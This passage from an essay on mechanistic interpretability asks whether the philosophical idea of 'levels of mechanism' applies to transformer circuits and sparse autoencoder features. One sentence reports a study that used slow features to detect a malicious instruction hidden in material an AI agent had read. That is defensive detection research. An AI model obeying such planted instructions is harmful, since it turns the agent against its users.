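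*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes activation patching and causal mediation analysis in the same mathematical language. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that some researchers define mechanistic interpretability as explanation by a complete causal pathway from input to output through intermediate representations. Such a pathway is nearly the same as the process that Craver and colleagues draw for the worm.

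If Şerban is right, interpretability researchers can carry on with the same experiments, but they can't treat a patching result as evidence of a difference in level. Suppose a researcher measures where the induction head attends. Patching the previous-token head's output changes this, and so does patching the keys that the induction head computes. The two results have the same form, even though only the keys are part of the induction head's own activity.

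A patching result may not identify a unique mediator. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that researchers often call a circuit a key mediator of a behaviour because ablating it changes the behaviour on the prompts they tried. This shows that the chosen ablation has an effect, but other circuits might pass the same test.

### When a backup hides the effect

Ablation can also miss real components. People have two kidneys, and either alone can regulate the concentration of the blood. Removing one usually makes no measurable difference, but Craver and colleagues rightly count both as components.

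The simplest version in a network is an OR gate, whose output is 1 if component A or component B is active. If both are active, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so neither seems to matter when tested alone. Removing both takes the output to 0. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, and they call the circuit faithful if the behaviour survives. This test can also miss a component, because a circuit with only A or only B passes, although the full mechanism contains both.

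The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of the right name, and earlier researchers had documented eight backup heads that can take over from them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the other 141 heads in two ways and measures how well each ranking identifies the backups. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

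| How the heads are ranked | Score |
|---|---|
| effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| growth in that effect once the name movers are gone | 0.94 |

Neuroscientists have used the same strategy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement, so each side could evidently restore the other.

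A backup head is a redundant component of the intact model's mechanism if it was already copying the name before the damage. If it was idle, it belongs only to the mechanism that took over afterward. Ablating the backup head alone can't distinguish these cases, because the effect may be small in both.

A head may instead have been working against the name movers all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that some apparent self-repair comes from a coupling that already exists in the intact model. It finds seven heads in the name task that follow its dose rule, and all of them are counterweights. Removing what a counterweight opposes also reduces its opposition, so the output falls by less than expected. This can look like repair even though no backup has taken over. A counterweight would be a component both before and after the ablation, though one that reduces the output.

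Craver and colleagues see some promise in handling redundancy with an older idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Under this idea, something counts as a component if it is a necessary part of some collection that is jointly sufficient for the phenomenon, even if other collections would also be sufficient. A and B in the OR gate both qualify. An idle backup would too, so a researcher still has to establish which collections were active on the text being studied.

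### Composing and feeding

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes a circuit as something that converts one set of features into another. That would make features the circuit's inputs and outputs, not components one level below it. People often describe features as the parts of circuits instead, which suggests an ordering with features at the bottom, circuits made of features above them, and more complex features made by those circuits at the next level.

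The puzzle comes from confusing two relations, composing and feeding. A component composes a larger mechanism when its activity is part of the mechanism's activity. It feeds another component when its output is part of that component's input. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit's edges as one node's output contributing to another's input. Edges therefore represent feeding, while composing is the relation between a node and the whole circuit.

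In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook discuss an example that shows how easily a component's inputs can be mistaken for its parts. Researchers at OpenAI analysed a curve-detecting circuit that spans five early layers and about 50,000 weights of InceptionV1, an image network. They summarised it by saying that simple edge filters turn into rough lines, which build lines and early curves, which are in turn "composed into" curves. But the line detectors are parts of the circuit, not of the curve detectors. They are in an earlier layer, provide input to the curve detectors, and would still detect lines if someone deleted the curve detectors.

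| Component | In relation to | Relation | One level lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK circuit | its induction head | composes | yes |
| previous-token head | the induction head | feeds | no |
| previous-token head | the induction circuit | composes | yes |
| line detector | a curve detector | feeds | no |
| line detector | the curve circuit | composes | yes |

Language-model research has the same terminology problem. Elhage and colleagues use "K-composition" for a kind of what we call feeding, in which one head supplies information for another head's keys, as the previous-token head does for the induction head.

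Once we separate these relations, the ladder disappears, because none of them places a feature at a higher level just for coming later. Consider a feature that one circuit produces and a later circuit uses in producing its own output. The feature is a component of the later circuit, so it is one level below that circuit. It is also the output of the earlier circuit, and Craver and colleagues hold that the input and output of a process lie outside it, neither above nor below. If a researcher describes the two circuits as one longer circuit, the feature becomes an intermediate step, and so a component of the whole.

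Features and circuits form a part-whole order only once a researcher has fixed the mechanism and its endpoints. The order need not be a tree, because the same feature may take part in several circuits, and the same neuron in several features. It also isn't clear that neurons and features are related as levels of mechanism. A feature's strength is little more than a weighted sum of neuron values, and neurons in the same layer don't interact while the model processes a text, so they have hardly any of the organisation that makes parts into a mechanism.

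### Bringing mechanisms to AI

Kästner and Crook argue that once AI systems become complex enough, researchers should study them as biologists study organisms. They picture the result as a nested hierarchy, with the system's behaviour at the top, the components that produce it below, and subcomponents below those. But most of what they report about the curve circuit is a long chain of components at the same level, each feeding into the next. The strongest evidence that the researchers who studied the circuit had found its components came when one of them set the weights of a new network by hand, following the circuit's design, and its responses to the same images were very similar to the original's.

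Rabiza also describes image networks as multilevel mechanisms, in which convolution helps classify an image by scanning it for patterns. This fits Craver and Bechtel's definition, because scanning is a component activity of classifying. Rabiza says that later layers capture more abstract shapes, but this describes content and stages of processing, so it doesn't show that later layers are higher levels of mechanism.

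Rabiza considers the objection that a neural network may lack the concrete parts that a mechanism needs. A network is a mathematical object, which computers usually run as operations on large matrices, without a separate physical device for each neuron. He replies that we can treat a description of a network as a mechanism sketch, which deliberately leaves out some structural detail. We can also treat the network as a functional mechanism, whose parts we identify by what they do in the computation rather than by their material. He points out that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini says the same of Turing machines. This is enough for Craver and Bechtel's definition, provided that "part" doesn't mean a part in space. A head's level then doesn't depend on whether its weights are stored on one chip or several.

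In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed a more general procedure for getting from experiments to mechanisms. A researcher first has to ask how far a result depends on the method of measurement, and then work through five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons or circuits, as a hypothesis.
2. Check that the network uses the information it represents.
3. Find out what a component does, and not only that it matters.
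4. Find out how the components' roles depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the original choice of what to study.

Principles 3 and 4 apply to levels. An ablation can show that a head matters without showing what it does, and knowing what each head does is not enough to explain how the heads work together. Craver and Bechtel define a component as something organised with others so that the whole performs its activity, so identifying one requires knowing that it matters, what it does and how it works with the others. An ablation alone is therefore rarely enough to place a head at a lower level than a circuit.

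Hu and colleagues use "level" more loosely than this. They describe studies of activity across whole populations of neurons as one level more complex than studies of circuits, and recommend testing a proposed explanation against evidence from adjacent levels. That may be good advice, but a population of neurons doesn't consist of circuits. Moving from studying circuits to studying populations changes how a researcher divides up and describes the network, and doesn't necessarily lead from a component to the mechanism it belongs to.

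## When do two components sit at the same level?

The previous-token head and the induction head are each one level below the induction circuit, and neither is part of the other. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver gave a condition for being at the same level that fits this case. Eronen (2013), in *No Levels, No Problems*, quotes it. X and S are at the same level only if:

- X and S are components in the same mechanism;
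- X's activity is not a component in S's activity;
- S's activity is not a component in X's activity.

The words "only if" make this a necessary condition, so it can rule out that two things are at the same level but can't establish that they are. But Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, points out that a few pages later Craver also treats the condition as sufficient. For Bechtel, the working parts of a mechanism make up a level. The two heads are at the same level on Bechtel's version, and also on Craver's if the condition is sufficient, even though they are in different layers and one uses the other's output.

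Eronen argues that this criterion fails once the components have parts of their own. His examples come from the retina. He doesn't discuss neural networks, so the transformer versions below are not his.

### Parts of parts

Rod cells and cone cells are both components in the retina's mechanism for turning light into nerve signals. Neither is part of the other, so they are at the same level. A rod also contains sodium channels. Blocking one changes the retina's response, and shining light on the retina changes the channel. The channel therefore passes Craver's test of mutual manipulability and counts as a component of the whole mechanism. Neither the rod's channel nor a cone is part of the other, so they are also at the same level.

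The same thing happens in the induction circuit. Ablating the induction head's QK circuit changes the prediction, and changing the text changes what the QK circuit computes, so it is a component of the whole circuit. The criterion then gives three verdicts:

- the previous-token head is at the same level as the induction head;
- the previous-token head is at the same level as the induction head's QK circuit;
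- the QK circuit is at a lower level than the induction head.

Being at the same level isn't transitive. If it were, as being at the same height is, the first two verdicts would put the QK circuit at the same level as the induction head. Being a component of something is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The items in a partial order fall into levels only if "neither is above the other" is transitive. Transitivity fails whenever a mechanism has two separate components and one of them has a part of its own.

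If levels are assigned by counting steps down from the whole, a component's level depends on which intermediate parts a researcher recognises. Both heads would be one step down, and both of their QK circuits two. But a neuron is two steps below a circuit if its whole MLP is a component, and only one step below if the circuit uses that neuron and not the rest of the MLP. Potochnik describes a similar problem in biology in *Our World Isn’t Organized into Levels*. The next step down from an elephant is usually taken to be its organs, but many multicellular organisms have no organs, so a scheme that gives all of them the same next step has to go straight to cells.

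Eronen considers a different repair, on which two things are at the same level exactly when they are direct components of the same mechanism. A direct component of a mechanism is one that isn't also a component of another component in that mechanism. This removes the contradiction because the two heads are direct components of the induction circuit, while the QK circuit is a direct component of the induction head but not of the induction circuit.

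### Three cases against the repair

Rods and cones contain the same type of ion channel, with the same properties and size and corresponding roles in each cell. But the repaired criterion can never put a rod's channels at the same level as a cone's, because they are direct components of different cells. Similarly, if a circuit contains two induction heads, the criterion puts the heads at the same level but not their key matrices, even though the matrices have the same shape and do the same job.

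Eronen thinks this also undermines Craver's main example, the brain's mechanism for spatial memory, which is supposed to have four levels with all the relevant molecules at the lowest. Receptors of the same type in different kinds of neuron are components of different submechanisms, so there are many molecular levels instead of one, with no way to compare them.

A rod in the retina signals to the next cell, a bipolar cell, by releasing glutamate molecules that attach to binding sites on that cell. The molecules are components of small sacs in the rod, and the binding sites are components of receptors in the bipolar cell. The molecules and binding sites interact, but the criterion doesn't put them at the same level. Craver and Bechtel had argued that causes act only within a level, so Eronen concludes that their account of levels conflicts with their account of causation.

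A transformer offers an especially clear version of this case. Let O₁ and V₁ be the output and value matrices of the previous-token head, and K₂ the key matrix of the induction head. Take the text "a b c a b", and let x_b and x_c be the stream vectors at the first "b" and at "c". If the previous-token head attends entirely to the preceding position, then, leaving out normalisation and every other component:

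stream at "c" = x_c + O₁V₁x_b

induction head's key at "c" = K₂x_c + K₂O₁V₁x_b

The last term carries the information "preceded by b", which the induction head needs to find its match. It contains the product K₂O₁, so the circuit works only if K₂ reads the directions that O₁ writes. If this product were zero, the previous-token head would still write its information into the stream, but the induction head's keys would contain none of it. K₂ and O₁ interact, even though they are subcomponents of different components.

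Fazekas and Kertész (2011) argue in *Causation at different levels* that such cases are the norm. They hold that mechanistic explanation has to identify causal connections at higher levels with causal connections at lower ones. This is easy to accept for attention heads, because the previous-token head can influence the induction head only through what O₁ writes and what the induction head's own matrices read.

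In the last case, the direct components of one mechanism differ greatly in size. A rod's outer segment, which may contain billions of light-sensitive molecules, is a direct component of the rod's mechanism for responding to light. So are a single photon and a single sodium ion. Eronen puts the difference in scale at a factor of at least ten million. The differences in a network are smaller. In GPT-2 small, an attention head has 128 times as many weights as an MLP neuron. Both can be direct components of one circuit, as long as the neuron's whole MLP isn't itself a component.

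The difference in size is a problem only for someone who expects things at the same level to be similar in size. A circuit diagram can list heads next to single neurons and still be good. The ion channels show that the criterion differs from how people use the word "level". The glutamate case is more serious, because in it two parts of Craver and Bechtel's theory conflict.

### Craver's reply

By 2013, Craver had told Eronen that he no longer thought a criterion for being at the same level was necessary. In *Levels*, Craver says that two components of one mechanism are at the same level only in the weak sense that they aren't at different levels, and that being at the same level has no significance of its own. Some readers thought this circular, since it seems to define "same level" and "different level" by each other. He answers that he first defines "different level" by the relation between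 a component and its mechanism, and then defines "same level" as not being at different levels.

The philosopher Denis Martin, who wrote a commentary on Craver's *Mechanisms and Emergence* (2015), wanted a further factor, such as size or similarity, that unites the items at a level. Craver declines to supply one. He accepts that his weak relation isn't transitive, a problem Lindley Darden pointed out to him. He says that the metaphor of levels breaks down for things that aren't related as part and whole. Researchers can still group items by size, or by the instruments that detect them, but they are then using "level" in another sense.

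Martin favoured treating things as being at the same level if the same instruments detect them. Craver agrees that scientists often do this, but objects that new levels would then come into existence whenever somebody built a new instrument. Interpretability researchers have a similar habit. The features in one SAE's dictionary seem to belong together largely because one training run produced them, but a larger dictionary may split one of those features into several without any change in the network.

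The weak definition also removes the conflict over causation. In his reply to Martin, Craver says that causal claims are about things that are not at different levels. Glutamate and its binding site aren't part and whole, so they aren't at different levels, and the theory allows them to interact. The same is true of O₁ and K₂. The theory now rules out only causation between a whole and one of its own parts. Eronen also rejects this kind of causation, such as the retina as a whole causing one of its rods to fire, but he accepts causes that cross scales, as when an elephant squashes a fly.

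So the two philosophers now allow the same causes and disagree mostly about the word "level". Eronen objects that an account is no longer an account of levels if it allows things to be at different levels but never, in any real sense, at the same one. This seems right as a point about ordinary usage, but Craver's definition is still usable as long as nobody draws conclusions from two things being at the same level.

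The two attention heads are therefore not at different levels of mechanism. This is a weak conclusion, because it is equally true of the previous-token head and the induction head's QK circuit.

Craver has continued to defend levels. In his 2022 talk *Defending Levels*, he calls the proposal to eliminate them an over-reaction to a real problem. He recommends a "principled pluralism", which keeps several senses of "level" for different scientific purposes and answers his three questions separately for each. In 2025 he published *Defending levels by trading waves for trees* in the journal *Synthese*. Its title seems to allude to two pictures by Wimsatt that Craver had contrasted ten years earlier. The tree orders things by what they consist of. The waves show levels as peaks of regularity along a scale of size. Only the waves give a positive answer to the placement question, because they put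 things of similar size at the same level even if those things are unrelated.

### Doing without levels

Eronen would replace levels with two older notions, composition and scale. Composition is about which things are components of which. Scale is how things compare on a measurable quantity, such as size, speed or the strength of a force. He argues that the two are largely independent. For example, oxygen molecules can be direct components of things as different in scale as a steelmaking furnace, the atmosphere and a cell's respiration.

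Composition alone can't express everything people use levels for. A rod cell's activity causes a bipolar cell to fire and also causes the release of glutamate. The two effects seem to differ in kind, and philosophers would typically place glutamate at a lower level than the bipolar cell. But this glutamate isn't part of the bipolar cell. Eronen says instead that it is at a smaller and faster scale. A scale is continuous, so dividing it into a "molecular" and a "cellular" stretch is only a convenience.

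Eronen also doubts that scientists rely on levels as much as Craver suggests. The phrase "cellular level" appeared in only about 3.5% of the articles that *The Journal of Neuroscience* published over ten years (572 of roughly 16,500). This is weak evidence, because researchers can depend on an idea without using a particular phrase, and Eronen doesn't treat it as decisive.

We lose no information about the induction circuit under his proposal. The two heads compose the circuit, the previous-token head feeds into the induction head, and both heads would have the same number of weights in GPT-2 small. Each of these statements is clearer than saying that the heads are at the same level.

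Potochnik goes further and argues that the world isn't organised into levels at all. She examines six relations that people have used to define levels: part and whole, mechanism and component, size, timescale, realization and abstraction. These relations produce different orderings. For example, a solder joint in an old water system deforms very slowly, but the system failure it causes is sudden, so the smaller process is the slower one.

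She then asks whether any of the six relations is enough by itself to define levels. In her view, levels must at least allow comparisons between different things, so that one can say which parts of an elephant are at the same level as which parts of a tree. She says that none of the relations meets this requirement, because they yield nests instead of levels. A researcher can say what is inside what, but has no rule for matching the contents of one nest with those of another.

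This criticism applies only partly to transformers. Every layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and every head has the same four kinds of matrix, so the contents of one layer line up with those of another in an obvious way. Potochnik allows narrow exceptions like this, such as protein folding, where the structure is uniform enough for levels to be well defined. But a transformer's uniformity comes from its design. The circuits that form during training can use any mixture of heads and neurons, so her criticism applies to them in full.

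She also considers keeping levels as a rule of thumb, but worries that they mislead more often than they help. Studying the parts of a system doesn't require assigning them to levels, and expecting levels can make researchers overlook influences from outside the system. The talk *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels*, from the same 2022 symposium as Craver's, also proposes dropping the term except in its most specific uses.

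Fazekas, in *Flat Mechanisms*, keeps mechanistic explanation but drops the idea of levels. On this view, a whole is a module, which is a stable group of units within a larger set of interacting units. A boundary or feedback loop partly shields the units inside from outside influence. The module's input is the input to some of its units, and its output is the output of others. From outside, the module behaves like a single unit, and explaining it means describing the units inside. Describing those units instead of the module adds detail but doesn't change the level of the thing described.

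An attention head fits this description well. Its input is the input to its Q, K and V matrices, its output is the output of O, and no other component can access the queries and keys in between. The induction circuit fits less well because what the previous-token head writes stays in the residual stream, where every later component can read it. Other components can also write to the stream before the induction head reads it. The circuit therefore has no boundary of the kind Fazekas describes, which may be one reason researchers find it hard to say where a circuit ends.

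Kistler (2025) objects that Craver, Glennan and Povich's view of components as lying causally between input and output leaves no mechanisms with several levels, only chains of causes at some hypothetical fundamental level. He proposes building a separate causal model for each level, then merging these into one model that contains both causal and part-whole relations. This preserves levels, but the researcher has to know which variables belong to the same level before building the separate models.

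### Criteria for networks

Interpretability researchers might still want a rule for grouping components, if only to decide which ones to compare. At least five such rules exist, and they disagree even on simple cases. The table shows how each rule classifies four pairs of components in an induction circuit, assuming the circuit has two induction heads in different layers and a useful neuron in the same layer as one of them.

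| Criterion | Previous-token head and induction head | The two induction heads | O₁ and K₂ | An induction head and the neuron in its layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same layer | no | no | no | yes |
| direct parts of one circuit | yes | yes | no | yes |
| similar size | yes | yes | yes | no |
| same causal role | no | yes | no | no |
| same variable in a high-level model | no | yes | perhaps | depends on the neuron |

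Sharing a layer is the easiest criterion to apply. It covers any two heads or neurons, and it is transitive. But a layer is a stage of processing, which makes it a poor guide to what belongs together in a mechanism. Fittschen and colleagues' three small models each formed an induction head in a different place. If layers were levels, the same kind of head would be at a different level in some of these models than in others, for reasons unrelated to how it works. Components in one layer aren't at exactly the same stage either, because the MLP's input includes the output of the attention heads in its layer.

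Requiring two components to be direct parts of the same circuit is closest to Craver's original idea, and it gives the expected result for the two heads. But this criterion doesn't apply to components of different circuits, and its results depend on how the circuit is divided into components. If a researcher treats both induction heads as one larger component, neither is a direct part of the circuit any longer, so neither counts as being at the same level as the previous-token head.

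The criterion of causal role handles Eronen's ion channels well. It groups the key matrices of two induction heads because they do the same job, wherever they are. It also allows different kinds of component to do the same job. In Olsson and colleagues' modified one-layer models, for example, a change to how the network computes its keys replaced the previous-token head, which has far more weights. However, the criterion separates the two heads in the standard circuit because they have different roles, and that distinction isn't really about levels. A heart and a lung also have different roles, but most people would call both of them organs. Causal role is more useful for deciding whether components in different networks correspond.

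A researcher can also begin with a simpler model of the computation, with one variable for the mark "preceded by b", another for the matched position and another for the copied token. Two components would sit at the same level if they carry the same variable. This groups components by their part in the algorithm and ignores irrelevant differences in size and place. O₁ and K₂ might sit at the same level, since O₁ writes the mark and K₂ turns it into part of a key. But the grouping depends entirely on the chosen model, and a model with separate variables for the written mark and the key would separate them.

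Any two groups of weights can be compared by size, whatever circuits they belong to. But calling them similar requires a cut-off, and similarity isn't transitive. If "similar" means differing by less than a factor of ten, a group of 1,500 weights is similar to one of 10,000, which is similar to one of 90,000, but the smallest and largest differ by a factor of 60. Size is also uninformative where researchers most need help, because all the heads in GPT-2 small have the same number of weights, and the features in one SAE are all directions in the same space.

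### Features with a timescale

Features that can't be distinguished by size may still differ in timescale. An ordinary SAE treats each token separately, so it can't express that one feature concerns the current word and another the topic of the last page. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, July 2026) introduced an SAE that learns a timescale for every feature.

They first checked ordinary SAEs for a pattern to learn. After a feature had been active, the model's later activations stayed more aligned with that feature's direction than usual. This alignment faded more slowly in real documents than in a control text made of sentences from different documents, so it seems to depend partly on the document's continuity.

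The new SAE gives each feature a state, h, which carries over from one token to the next. If a(t) is the feature's new activation at token t, then:

h(t) = λ · h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) · a(t)

The decoder rebuilds the network's activations from these states. Each feature has its own λ, which training raises if keeping the old state helps to reconstruct later tokens. Suppose a feature is active once, with strength 1, and then receives nothing more. With λ = 0.5, its state is 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, halving at every token. With λ = 0.99, its state starts at 0.01 and takes about 69 tokens to halve. With λ = 0.999, the highest value the design allows, halving takes almost 700 tokens.

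Luo and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on two language models, one with 160 million weights and the other with about 2 billion. Most features were fast, and a small tail were slow. They sorted the features into five groups by λ and measured how long the network's activations stayed aligned with each feature's direction. Alignment lasted longer in groups with higher λ, so the learned value does track a property of the activations. An earlier design assigns a fifth of its features to a "high-level" group in advance, but persistence didn't clearly separate those features from its low-level ones.

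Fast features were relatively more active at nouns, and slow features at punctuation and conjunctions. Slow features also reflected a text's topic. On sequences that switched between exam subjects, a simple classifier using only the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one using features the researchers had picked using subject labels. In another test, the researchers looked for traces of a malicious instruction hidden in material that an AI agent had read. Fast features were better for detecting it at the end of that material, but slow features retained more of the signal up to 350 tokens later.

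This is a scale in Eronen's sense. It lets a researcher compare any two features in the dictionary, including ones from unrelated circuits, and measures the difference in tokens. It doesn't divide the features into levels. For their comparisons, Luo and colleagues called the top 1% of features by λ slow and the bottom half fast, but they stress that λ varies continuously and that these thresholds are a choice.

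A slow feature for the topic of chemistry and a fast one for a chemical word could both be direct components of the same circuit, so a high λ does not place a feature higher in a mechanism. When Luo and colleagues call the contextual information in slow features "higher-level", they are describing its content, not the features' position in a mechanism.

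## Is there one correct way to divide a network into parts?

A level of mechanism needs a list of parts. The architecture defines the attention heads, so every researcher who studies GPT-2 small finds the same 144. To find features, researchers have to train an SAE, and the result depends on its dictionary size, training text and random initialization. One dictionary may contain a single feature for punctuation, and another may contain separate features for commas, periods and question marks. These dictionaries differ in grain, which is how finely they divide the network. A circuit that responds to punctuation then has one component or three, depending on the dictionary, and any levels built from those components also depend on it.

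### Joints or purposes

Sharkey and colleagues ask how to carve a neural network "at its joints", Plato's metaphor for dividing a thing along its natural boundaries. On this view, the network has parts of its own, and a method succeeds if it finds them. They consider it a weakness of SAEs that the features an SAE finds depend on the text it was trained on. For example, SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-format text had them.

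Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a list of true parts would have to be unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no part divides further). They call such parts canonical.

Williams and colleagues question the idea that a network has one correct list of parts, which they call the "One True Decomposition". They prefer explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models that cut across one another, each suited to a different aim. A researcher who wants to detect deception may need different parts from one who wants to know how a model generalises. They would still judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They also think that researchers often treat disagreement between dictionaries as a problem because they assume that only one division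 can be correct.

Even if a network has one correct division into parts, two feature dictionaries could disagree because each is correct but incomplete, like two short vocabularies of the same language. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that there is no correct division.

### If functions depend on perspective, do levels?

Philosophers have a more general argument against a single hierarchy of parts. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* aims it at Craver, who holds that a mechanism's function depends partly on what we want to explain. It runs roughly as follows:

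1. To find a mechanism's components, a researcher must first say what the mechanism does.
2. That function determines which causal interactions matter.
3. Things that interact causally are at the same level, according to Craver and Bechtel.
4. The interactions at one level settle which wholes lie above it and which parts lie below.
5. So if the function depends on the researcher's perspective, the levels do too.

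The paper supports the first step with the example of a grandfather clock. We could divide it into gears and springs, left and right halves, or metal and wood. The gears seem like the natural parts only because we already know that the clock keeps time.

Its main example is a pair of neurons. When one passes a signal to the other across a synapse, they interact, so they are at the same level. But neurons can also influence each other through electric fields, which groups of neurons produce together. Suppose the receiving neuron belongs to a group whose field affects the sending neuron. The field and the sending neuron then interact, so they are at the same level, and the receiving neuron is one level below because it helps produce the field. The two neurons are therefore at the same level in an explanation of the synaptic signal, but at different levels in an explanation of the field's effect.

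This example depends on the third step, which Craver has since weakened. On his later view, the receiving neuron is below the group that produces the field but not below the sending neuron, because it isn't part of the sending neuron, so the two hierarchies no longer conflict. The paper also describes a harder case, in which a neuron helps to produce a field and then responds to it. If the neurons' activity composes the field, a whole is acting on its own part, which Craver rules out. But the neurons arguably cause the field rather than compose it.

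This reply does not refute the first two steps, since components are always relative to a phenomenon. But once a researcher has chosen a phenomenon to explain, such as the continuation of repeated text, whether a given attention head contributes to it is a matter of fact.

SAEs have a different problem, because their training objective doesn't specify which function to explain. It trains them to reconstruct activations from a few features at a time, regardless of how the network uses those activations. The resulting features may be working parts, like the gears of a machine, or arbitrary divisions, like its left and right halves.

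### What happens as the dictionary grows

The pressure to use few features has a side effect that a small calculation shows. Suppose a network represents female names with a direction p, and whatever is special about the name "Lily" with a direction q. Both have length one and they are perpendicular. On the token "Lily" the activation is p + q, and an SAE can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

| Features used | Their strengths | Penalty |
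|---|---|---|
| p and q | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| one combined feature, (p + q)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Training favours the combined feature because it has the smaller penalty. The feature for female names then stays inactive on "Lily". Researchers call this feature absorption. The general feature remains, but it does not activate in cases that more specific features have taken over. In feature splitting, only the specific features remain.

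Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found this gap in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one was active on "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature. A researcher who ablated the general feature in the larger dictionary might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat "Lily" as a female name.

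To find out what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They then inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and adding the feature duplicated it. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure", so smaller dictionaries are incomplete as well as coarser.

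The next experiment tested whether the features of a large dictionary are atomic. A second SAE was trained on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features, as if those vectors were activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each vector. It split the vector for "Einstein" into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's units, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

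This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are combinations, but weaker evidence about the network itself. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and any vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. The "Einstein" vector may be close to a sum that includes "Germany" even if the network never performs that addition. The sum also doesn't show that "Germany" is one level of mechanism below "Einstein", because a term in a sum doesn't necessarily contribute an activity to a mechanism.

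Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several sizes and choose one that suits the task. Bussmann and colleagues instead train several grains at once. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has one ordered dictionary and a list of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss is

‖h − ĥ(m₁)‖² + ‖h − ĥ(m₂)‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ(mₙ)‖²

where h is the activation and ĥ(m) is its reconstruction from the first m features alone. If the "Lily" feature comes late in the order, the early features still have to rebuild "Lily" without it, so the feature for female names must stay active there. In an artificial test with a known tree of general and specific features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption and the Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, Matryoshka SAEs were better at isolating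 and erasing particular concepts, though slightly worse at reconstruction.

Bussmann and colleagues describe the result as features at multiple levels of abstraction. These levels differ in how fine-grained their content is, and the researcher's choice of dictionary sizes helps determine where one level ends and the next begins. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the method doesn't guarantee that the same features will recur in separate runs.

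### Same network, same data, different features

SAEs can learn different features even when they are the same size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

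They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did the pairing once with encoder vectors and once with decoder vectors, and counted a pair as shared if it appeared both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Vectors that meet this threshold can be up to about 46 degrees apart, so shared features can still differ, but two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost never that close.

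The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other SAE was unrelated.

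Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a useful division of activations, not a universal list of the features the model uses. This is reasonable for any single SAE. But we would also expect some clear features to appear in only one run if the network had far more features than any dictionary can hold and each run found a different selection.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that researchers have been too quick to accept the disagreement. If features change from run to run, nobody can replicate a circuit made of them, and the work of interpreting them has to start again with each new SAE. They propose reporting a consistency score. For two dictionaries of n features with decoder vectors aᵢ and bⱼ of length one, the score is

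(1/n) · Σ |aᵢ · bⱼ|

where the sum runs over the best one-to-one pairing. Identical dictionaries score 1, whatever order their features are in.

On the residual stream of Pythia-160M, the best SAEs tested scored about 0.80. They were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features on each token instead of penalising activity. The score is the average similarity between paired features, not the share of features that matched. A dictionary in which 70% of pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45 would also score 0.80. Frequent features were much more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 in the most frequent group and 0.51 in the rarest. Matched features with similar vectors also tended to get similar descriptions, so the score reflects what the features represent.

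Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than SAEs with a penalty, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. Song and colleagues tuned every design for consistency and studied the residual stream instead of an MLP's output, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

Their most useful result comes from artificial data, where they knew the true features and could compare each dictionary with them:

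| True features | Dictionary size | Match with the truth | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
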